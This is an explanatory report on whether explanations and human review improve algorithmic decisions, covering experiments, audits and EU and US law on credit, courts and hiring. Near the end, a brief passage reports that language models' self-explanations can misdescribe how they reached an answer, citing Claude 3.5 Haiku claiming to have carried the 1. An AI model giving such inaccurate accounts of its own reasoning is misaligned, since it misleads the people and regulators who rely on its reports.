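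If Ostinelli and colleagues are right, our lender could take advantage of this by adding one line to its letters: "You can ask us how we reached this decision." Applicants who never asked might still feel that they understood the refusal, and they could far outnumber those who asked and received an explanation.

### When the decision goes against the reader

Reassurance could do more harm in a court case than in a nutrition app, because someone who loses in court has to decide whether to contest the ruling. In an experiment described in UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers at that school and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received a general account of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no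 explanation.

On a seven-point scale, explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with the general explanation and 4.33 with the explanation of the recommendation. These changes are sizeable, but trust ended up only near the middle of the scale, and the average person still leaned towards an appeal.

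The general account contained nothing about the person's own case, so it could not reveal a mistake in that case or provide grounds for appeal. It still lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for the account of the recommendation. The researchers found that explanations worked mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. They estimated that this feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

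They see this as a way for courts to strengthen the legitimacy of AI-assisted rulings, which would be welcome if the rulings were sound. But an explanation that protected people would make them less likely to appeal sound rulings and more likely to appeal unsound ones. An overall fall in the intention to appeal doesn't show which rulings people would leave unchallenged.

Other evidence suggests that readers do care about content. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge the fairness of three kinds of public decision: a refugee's request to move to another city, a child's daycare place and a student's admission to a master's course. A person made the decision in some versions and a machine in others. The reasons took one of five forms:

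1. No reason.
2. A statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations.
3. The general criteria for such decisions.
4. The criteria, plus an account of how the facts of this case led to the outcome.
5. The criteria, plus a change to the facts that would have led to a different outcome.

People generally rated machine decisions as less fair than human ones. Reasons about the individual case made decisions seem fairer than more abstract reasons or none. The improvement was larger for machines, which narrowed the gap and in some cases practically closed it.

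So a specific reason makes a decision seem fairer than a vague formula does. This may not conflict with the Dublin result, where a general account did nearly as well as a specific one, because that result concerns trust and appeals. But Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves and attached them to imaginary decisions, so readers could tell that a reason was specific but not whether it was true. A lender's letter citing "14 months of credit history" would presumably seem just as fair if the network had hardly used that figure.

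### Professionals and charts that made no sense

MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which Harmanpreet Kaur, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues watched 11 AI professionals at Microsoft use two popular interpretability tools, which produce charts of what a model has learned from its training data. The model was trained on US census data on income, and the researchers designed the tasks to resemble a data scientist's routine work.

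The charts sometimes helped the professionals notice missing values in the data. More often, the professionals misread the charts or trusted them too much, and some couldn't describe what a chart showed. The tools made them more eager to deploy the model, even when they felt something was wrong with it. This happened even after the researchers manipulated the output so that the explanations made no sense.

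A survey of about 200 other machine-learning professionals found similar confusion. Many were willing to use the charts to decide whether to release a model, though they admitted that they did not understand the underlying mathematics. Kaur was particularly surprised that people made up stories to justify oddities. She and her colleagues had not allowed for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. People showed this bias toward the charts, although such tools are supposed to guard against it.

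The sample was only eleven people from one company, and they were pretending to release a model. But the result fits a pilot study, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), in which people who knew more about AI gave higher ratings to automated decisions that came with explanations. Knowledge of AI correlated at 0.52 with how fair people found the information they received and at 0.48 with how much they trusted the decision-maker. The correlations can't show whether knowledgeable people were better at recognising good explanations, more impressed by anything that looked technical, or both.

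### Explanations of wrong advice

To test whether explanations help people catch an algorithm's errors, researchers need to include some errors in the experiment. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, participants read a CV, saw an algorithm's suitability score from 0 to 100%, and then gave their own. Three of the algorithm's scores matched the ratings of a panel of six graduate students in organisational psychology. The other three were 40% too low.

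Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered each score. When the score was wrong, the chart contained clues. In one chart, an applicant's final grade counted strongly against them, although their CV listed an above-average grade, and their English counted as a weakness, although they were fluent. Hunsicker and colleagues expected people to notice the error by comparing the chart with the CV.

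People who saw the charts felt that they understood the algorithm better than people who did not (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale), but they were no more surprised by the wrong scores. They also stayed closer to those scores. When the scores were accurate, the charts made no difference. In the terms of the loan officers' table, the explanations increased acceptance of wrong advice and did not change acceptance of correct advice.

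This effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variation in how far people departed from the wrong scores, and it came from an exploratory analysis after the researchers' main prediction about explanations had failed. Participants did notice that something was off with the wrong scores, moving an average of 26.9 points away from them, compared with 14.7 points away from accurate ones. Around 40% had some recruiting experience, which made no difference to the result.

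Hunsicker and colleagues suspect that the presence of a chart persuaded people more than its content did. The content may also have mattered, because a row of low bars repeats the verdict that the applicant is unsuitable. A comparison with an empty chart, which Eiband and colleagues recommend, would help show how much the content mattered.

In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) went further by testing explanations of decisions made without reasons. They told 162 people that a system called SAL3 would help them sort items into two categories, but SAL3 chose its answers at random and was wrong half the time. In each of eight tasks, participants gave their own answer, rated their confidence, saw SAL3's answer, and could then change theirs. Some participants also saw a plausible justification for SAL3's answer, which software had loosely based on the data.

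People could not easily tell right answers from wrong ones in these tasks. Those who saw justifications changed their answers to match SAL3's significantly more often, felt more confident in their final answers and trusted the system more. The extra trust was unfounded, because attaching a justification to a randomly chosen answer does not make it more likely to be right.

A true account of the model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sadeghi and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants who could see a model's workings stayed closer to its predictions, right or wrong, than participants who saw only the predictions. The researchers had expected those who saw the workings to be better at spotting and correcting large errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) likewise found that explanations did not significantly protect hospital clinicians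 from the advice of a deliberately biased model.

### How much explanations add on average

Single experiments can be unlucky or badly designed, so it helps to combine them. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options and their answers were either right or wrong. The measure is the standardised mean difference:

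(average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from person to person. If it is 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations is 0.9 percentage points of accuracy.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
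| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The apparent benefit of explanations in the first row, which covers about 4,600 people, includes the benefit of the advice itself. The second row shows only what explanations added, which was very little among 7,706 people. Better studies found smaller benefits. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the estimate was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. "Risk of bias" here refers to weaknesses such as unclear random assignment or dropping participants after the fact.

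The difference was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but chance could easily account for this variation. These experiments tested whether a person with the AI's advice picks the right answer. Our applicant wants to know what to change, so a counterfactual may still be the most useful form of explanation for her.

An average near zero could hide large benefits in some settings and large harms in others. Haag found some sign of this, but it came mostly from a few unusual results. When Haag removed five of them, the average was still only 0.10, and most of the variation between studies beyond what chance would produce disappeared.

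Even a real gain of 0.09 would not show that explanations help people recognise errors. Haag's measure is overall accuracy, which can rise just because people agree more often with a network that is usually right, as the loan officers in the invented example did. To rule this out, a study has to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, as Hunsicker and colleagues did.

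### When an explanation makes an answer cheap to check

Some experiments do find that explanations help people catch mistakes. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that the results depend largely on how easily a person can judge the answer. Checking a route drawn through a maze, for example, takes much less effort than finding one. In a well-known case they cite, an image classifier had learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. When an explanation showed people the snow, they rightly trusted the classifier less. They did not need to know how a network works to recognise the mistake.

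Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose work Sadeghi and colleagues draw on, explain this in terms of costs and benefits. People rely too much on AI when following the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, and both are hard work. A simple version of the idea is that someone checks a piece of advice when

q × V > C

where *q* is the chance they give to the advice being wrong, *V* is what they would gain by catching the error, and *C* is the cost of checking. Suppose a loan officer thinks there is a 10% chance that a recommendation is wrong. Catching an error would save 30 minutes of trouble later, and checking the whole file takes 10 minutes. The expected saving is 3 minutes, so the officer doesn't check. If an explanation points to the one record that matters, and checking it takes 2 minutes, the officer does.

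But the explanation may also reassure the officer. If it convinces them that the chance of an error is only 5%, the expected saving drops to 1.5 minutes, which is less than the 2 minutes the check takes. The explanation makes checking quicker but also makes it seem less necessary, and which effect is larger will vary from task to task.

This may be why the bar charts failed in the hiring experiment. All the information needed to spot the error was on the same page, but participants had to compare five bars with a CV and decide whether each bar was reasonable, which is nearly as much work as rating the applicant from scratch. An explanation has to make checking a decision less work than doing the task without help.

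Explanations add little when a task is very easy, because people can rely on their own judgement. Sadeghi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that included two tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, and answering questions from a law school entrance test. Participants were up to three times as likely to report mostly ignoring the AI when judging texts as when answering the law school questions. Explanations should therefore be most useful for tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. Solving a maze fits that description better than making a credit decision does.

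How easy a decision is to check also depends on who is checking. If the lender's software omits a joint account from the applicant's record, the applicant can see at once that "14 months of credit history" is wrong. To the loan officer, it looks like an ordinary reason for refusal, so the explanation can make the officer more comfortable with a refusal based on the error.

No form of explanation was best overall, but the form can matter within a particular task. Haag cites a study by Herm on classifying medical images, in which explanations of why the model gave its answer took less mental effort and led to better performance than explanations that gave people more to work through. In an investment task, by contrast, Bauer and colleagues found that explanations of the same general type changed how people weighed the information, sometimes for the worse. Explanations may also teach people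 something they can use later. Haag excluded experiments that gave explanations only after each task, so the small average is little evidence about learning.

### From online tasks to real decisions

Most of this evidence comes from people with little to lose. Participants in the hiring experiment spent about 13 minutes on it, and no applicant's career depended on their ratings. SAL3's users took part for a chance to win one of two €25 gift cards. The people in the Dublin study had not lost a case, paid a lawyer or lived through the events in dispute. Their answers show how an explanation affects what people expect to do, which can differ from what they would do with a deadline and money at stake.

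Real stakes could push the results in either direction. A real litigant has a strong reason to read the explanation closely, knows the facts of the case and may have a lawyer who can find the weak points. This would make explanations more useful than they appear in experiments. On the other hand, losing is tiring and expensive, and a courteous explanation might give someone who already wants to stop a reason to do so.

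Staff who use a system every day also differ from online participants. They may get bored, but they can learn where the system tends to go wrong, which participants can't do from six job applicants or eight labelling tasks. Half of the scores in the hiring experiment and half of SAL3's answers were wrong. A lender would be unlikely to keep a system that failed so often. If only one recommendation in 50 were wrong, officers would have less reason to look for errors and less practice in finding them.

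Field data could answer some of these questions. Cadario's advertising test recorded real behaviour, but a click only shows interest in an app. A court could record how many people appeal, and how many of those appeals succeed, with and without explanations. The share of appeals that succeed should rise if explanations deter only hopeless appeals, and stay the same if they deter good and bad appeals equally. The justice system does not currently track this kind of thing. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review which found that measurements of AI's performance in the justice system cover operational efficiency, and not whether it helps people deal with their legal problems.

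## Experiments and field studies of human review

A refused loan applicant may appeal, or a loan officer may check her file before the letter goes out. In both cases, she depends on a person to catch the network's mistakes. That person must notice that the output is wrong, know the right answer better than the network does, and have the time and authority to change it. An officer who sees that the software left out a joint account may still let the refusal stand if there are forty more files to clear that day.

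*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), lists several of these conditions as assumptions, including that reviewers have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system.

Reviewers can also make things worse, by overturning decisions that were right. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions but spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Review then changes the share of right decisions by

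e × c − (1 − e) × s

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly changes 5% of its right decisions. The reviewer then corrects 4% of all decisions and makes 4.5% wrong, so accuracy falls by half a percentage point. A more accurate model is harder to improve on. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time and the reviewer still corrected 40% of its errors, the reviewer would have to wrongly change fewer than about 1 in 120 right decisions to improve accuracy.

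### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias: omission errors, in which the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation and overlooks the evidence against it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

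Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias, in that people who have seen software make mistakes may discount its advice even when it does better than they do. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks such as flying an aircraft or diagnosing a disease, where a correct answer exists at the time. They have mostly found aversion in forecasts of what people will do, some of which are bound to be wrong. A loan decision is such a forecast, so a loan officer might well be too ready to ignore the network.

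How often reviewers disagree with a system is weak evidence of either tendency, because reviewers should rarely overrule a good system. In Catalonia, officials disagree 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues find this worrying because only 18% of the prisoners whom RisCanvi rates as high-risk go on to reoffend, a figure the officials probably don't know. But 18% could be well above the rate for other prisoners. If so, the rating would be useful and the officials would be right to take it seriously.

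### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

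The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes. In a separate game, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

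Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 had no advice, 474 had advice from the fair software and 477 had advice from the generic software. The researchers told the group with the generic software that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen explained each recommendation with plus or minus signs next to the applicant's characteristics, so a user of the generic software could see two pluses next to "male" and two minuses next to "female".

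The professionals followed the generic software as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever version they had, but the groups with advice earned no more than the group without it.

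The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Professionals without advice favoured women, although 51% had said they preferred men. The fair software eliminated this bias, and the generic software reversed it, putting women at a disadvantage. On nationality, professionals without advice favoured Germans. The fair software did not reduce this bias, and the generic software led to discrimination against Italians.

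Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That describes how rarely they followed the advice, but it does not mean the women were protected from the system's bias. Reviewers can disregard most of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias, because a small effect in the same direction adds up over thousands of decisions. The explanation openly displayed the discrimination, but that did not help the women either.

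Professionals' personal preferences influenced their choices about as much with either kind of software as with none. This finding does not fully support the researchers' further claim that professionals overrode the fair software partly to suit their own prejudices.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Reviewers with these priorities may have the authority to change a discriminatory decision but little inclination to use it. The participants also doubted that software could rate an interview, and believed they could do it better themselves. The experiment did not test that belief, because they saw only six facts about each applicant.

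### Leaving the worst advice alone

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how US high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each of 20 students, participants saw nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background, and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. 108 participants had to accept the recommendation, while the other 184 could change it.

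Participants who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time, and made it slightly worse on average. Their predictions were off by 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for the group that had to accept it. They were less likely to change a recommendation when it was off by 26 points or more (60% of the time, compared with 64% for smaller errors), and when they did change it, they moved it less (9.6 points, compared with 11.3).

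The participants may have been careful and still missed the model's worst errors. They had the same nine facts as the model, and those errors concerned students who did unusually well or badly for their profile. Nothing on the screen could have identified those students. This doesn't explain why participants intervened less on the worst recommendations, though they were generally reluctant to change very high or very low ones.

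Being able to intervene made people happier with the algorithm. Participants chose the model over an equally accurate person 66% of the time when they had to accept its result, and this rose by 7 percentage points when they could change it. Those who could change the result were also more confident in their final predictions (48 out of 100, against 41), although these were less accurate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* finds strong evidence in the wider research that adding a person makes people more willing to accept AI, but much less evidence that the person reduces its risks. Human review, like explanations, can therefore reassure people even when it doesn't reduce the risks.

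### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight.

The first is that people cannot do what these policies require. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. People struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones and tend to overrule accurate ones. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

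Green also claims that the policies legitimize flawed systems, because the promise of human oversight eases concerns that should stop an agency from using the systems at all. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld the sentence in question because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

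Human oversight also provides someone to blame when an AI system makes a mistake. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Although the chief of police had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, he and the companies behind it blamed the investigators, who had not chosen to use it.

The second claim doesn't depend entirely on the first. Green argues that even if frontline reviewers were reliable, making them the safeguard would reduce the pressure on the people who choose and build the systems. The first claim is more open to challenge, because much of the evidence for it comes from experiments on people with no experience of the work. Green mentions one study in which experienced staff did catch a system's errors.

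### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored most reports from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk reports uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the tool wrong data, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

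De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The outcomes mostly supported the workers' judgment, since more than half of the underscored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. Workers were about equally likely to investigate a report that belonged in the highest-risk group however low its displayed score was.

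Workers were worse at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool placed in the highest-risk group, and 57% of those it placed there by mistake. Some of the misplaced reports may have deserved investigation for other reasons, but the nine-point difference is small. At lower scores, there was no clear sign that workers noticed when a score was too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well mainly because they had heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was not, and because they had learned the job before there was a score. The tool gave no explanations, and the researchers are unsure whether these would have helped. A list of the tool's inputs might have shown workers the fault, or it might have satisfied them and kept them from opening the records.

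This was not a randomised experiment, and it measured decisions mostly against what the tool should have displayed, which could itself be wrong. Most of the errors were small. Still, it shows that trained staff can catch a real fault in a working system, at least when the system has lost information that they can find elsewhere, as the students in Zurich could not. Our applicant's missing joint account is a fault of this type.

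### Judges and risk scores

Judges in several US states see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, or what sentence to impose. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on such scores and conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most. The strongest evidence comes from the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases. Judges given recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment tool followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly restrictive and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

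Whether a judge is wrong to override an algorithm depends on the algorithm. The judges overrode the tool 30% of the time, but following it more closely could have made outcomes worse. An analysis that compared the tool's recommendations with decisions judges made alone found that the tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often. Simulations of a different algorithm, built by researchers, suggest that using it to replace judges' release decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

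Whether human review improves decisions also depends on the judge. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. The better judges were less likely to release people who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Extra information therefore helped only the judges who could tell what was relevant.

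Overrides can also introduce bias. In Virginia, judges tended to depart from the sentencing tool's advice in favour of young defendants, but gave Black defendants longer sentences than it recommended. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite similar evidence from Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a recommendation and impose harsher bail conditions when the defendant was Black. They also cite a study of the Allegheny hotline that found the opposite effect. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9% when workers used their own judgement, but would have been 20% if they had always followed the tool.

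Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too much on the scores. In Virginia, the scores' influence even declined over time. Catalan officials, by contrast, almost always agree with RisCanvi. But judges are used to deciding alone and explaining their decisions in public, whereas officials using RisCanvi are asked only to confirm or modify its rating.

### Admissions officers and interchangeable scores

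Two equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, so an applicant's outcome could depend on which model an organisation happens to use. Lee and colleagues tested whether human decision-makers prevent this. They trained two models to predict admission to a selective US university, using the same method but slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores from 1 to 10 to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions cycle. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

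When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw.

That may be slightly too strong. The margin of error allows for an effect of up to about 1.1 percentage points, and since only about 4% of these applicants got in, an effect of that size would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment also measures officers' independence from the score, not their skill. Officers who never looked at the score would have passed this test even if their own judgement was poor. Lee and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether the decisions were right, since admissions have no agreed correct answer.

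### What makes review work better

The best-supported condition for useful human review is that the reviewer knows something the model does not. The Allegheny workers and the better judges both used information that their tools lacked or had lost. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which fits this pattern. People and AI together beat either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people on their own. They found that the people probably did well because they already knew some answers that the model got wrong, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. This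 evidence is indirect, because it compares studies or decisions after the fact. A direct test would give extra information to randomly chosen reviewers.

Reviewers could also decide before they see the advice, so that it can't anchor their judgement. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, rating the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave the right answer in two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half the participants gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change theirs. The other half saw the AI's answer before giving their judgement.

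| Share of participants who were right | Own judgement first | AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, in the case the AI got wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement, in both cases the AI got right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Verdict with the AI's wrong answer on screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Judging first protected people from bad advice, but they also lost the benefit of good advice. Most of the protection disappeared once they saw the AI's wrong answer, and the difference in the last row is not statistically significant. Only 25 of the 150 people confirmed the wrong answer, but another 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, confirmed that seeing wrong advice first distorts people's own judgements.

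Agudo and colleagues cite two other experiments, on pretrial release and on the carbohydrates in meals, in which people did better when they judged before seeing the model's output. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from laypeople in online or laboratory tasks. If the first judgement is the valuable one, an organisation could record it and send any disagreement with the model to a second reviewer, but these experiments did not test that.

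Showing reviewers the case for both sides has a similar drawback. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that got 75% of them right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers. Reading both arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after checking them online, even when the answers were wrong.

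There is less evidence on working conditions. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, and having to answer for one's decisions reduces it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, but the study did not test either.

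A lender would find it hard to give its loan officers feedback. It can tell them which approved borrowers failed to repay, but it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid. An officer who wrongly upholds a refusal will therefore not learn of the mistake, unless the lender approves some borderline applicants anyway to see whether they repay.

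## Legal duties to explain, to follow a process and to review, and their record

Some legislatures have made these safeguards compulsory. A lender in the European Union that lets software refuse a loan without human involvement must explain the refusal if the applicant asks, and must usually let the applicant appeal to a person. Lenders in the United States must give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. The EU has also passed rules on how developers build and test credit models, but these do not apply yet.

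The evidence on these duties comes from judgments, fines, audits and surveys. It is mostly about whether organisations complied with the law, and only occasionally about whether anyone got a better decision as a result.

### A refusal over €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law permits them, or if the person has explicitly agreed. In these cases, Article 15(1)(h) still entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

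Lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the decision made about that person. Before the GDPR took effect, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the regulation contained no such right. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, largely settled the question in February 2025.

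According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her a poor risk. She had a good credit score, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information nor an adequate reason for withholding it. The court that had to enforce this decision did not know what the firm should hand over, so it asked the CJEU.

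The CJEU ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access, according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard. The court suggested a company could tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

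The reason "short credit history" probably doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't show our applicant how the lender used the figure. The statement "With 26 months of history, you would have got the loan" comes closer to meeting it.

However, this right is firmly established only for decisions that software makes alone. If a loan officer genuinely makes the final decision, Article 22 does not apply, so a lender could weaken its duty to explain by adding human review. The CJEU narrowed this gap in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment by holding that a credit score can itself count as the decision, according to a Mondaq article on automated-decision rules. The article adds that under European guidance and some court rulings, rubber-stamping the software's output doesn't count as human involvement.

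### Models too opaque to explain

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published draft guidance on what a valid explanation must contain. The consultation on the draft closed on 26 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026). The AP planned to publish the final guidance later that year, according to CPDP's notice for a workshop on the draft, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

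Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation that organisations would have to give. The general explanation, usually given before any decision, covers the types of data and their overall weight. The specific explanation, given on request, covers the person's own data, the weight of each factor in that decision, and any intermediate scores or categories. The Dutch DPA also wants organisations to avoid words like "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found too unclear.

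The draft sorts models by how easily an organisation can explain them. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) gives its example of a clear model, which predicts the price of a house in euros:

price = 100,000 + 5,000 × floor area in square metres

Anyone can see that another square metre adds €5,000. For more complex models, including some neural networks, the draft discusses SHAP and counterfactuals but warns that they may not be enough. It cites a study that found no available technique explains a decision fully enough for the person to check it. The AP knows of no technique that is sufficient for the most opaque models. Before using such a model, an organisation would have to establish whether it could meet its duty to explain.

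The Mondaq article calls this one of the strictest positions so far, and interprets it as making fully automated decisions by an opaque language model practically impossible to reconcile with the law. The article argues, however, that the law does not generally require a perfect explanation, and that a company can still describe the data, its policies, the model version, how it validated the model and what human review is available. Most of this information concerns process, so it could help a regulator but would not tell our applicant why the lender refused her.

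The AP also rejects self-explanations by language models. If a model answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9, and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer without describing how it got there. Claude 3.5 Haiku did much the same when it claimed to have carried the 1. The AP cites a paper which concludes that language models cannot explain themselves. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since self-explanations do help observers predict models' decisions. But some mislead, and an applicant can't tell whether hers does, so the AP has good reason not to accept them as the legal explanation.

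A man in Finland asked why an automated system had refused him a loan. He learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. This counterfactual explanation exposed discrimination directly because the system used sex and language themselves as inputs, rather than proxies for them.

### "Principal reasons" in US credit law

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require them, both to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances. The rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers.

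A refusal notice must state the "principal reasons". The CFPB's official interpretation, as quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason.

The interpretation describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons, but does not require a particular one. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The two methods can produce different reasons, even for a scorecard that anyone can read. The averages below are invented, and the pass mark is 60.

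| | Our applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Income | 25 | 26 | 23 |
| Card debt | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 55 | 80 | 61 |

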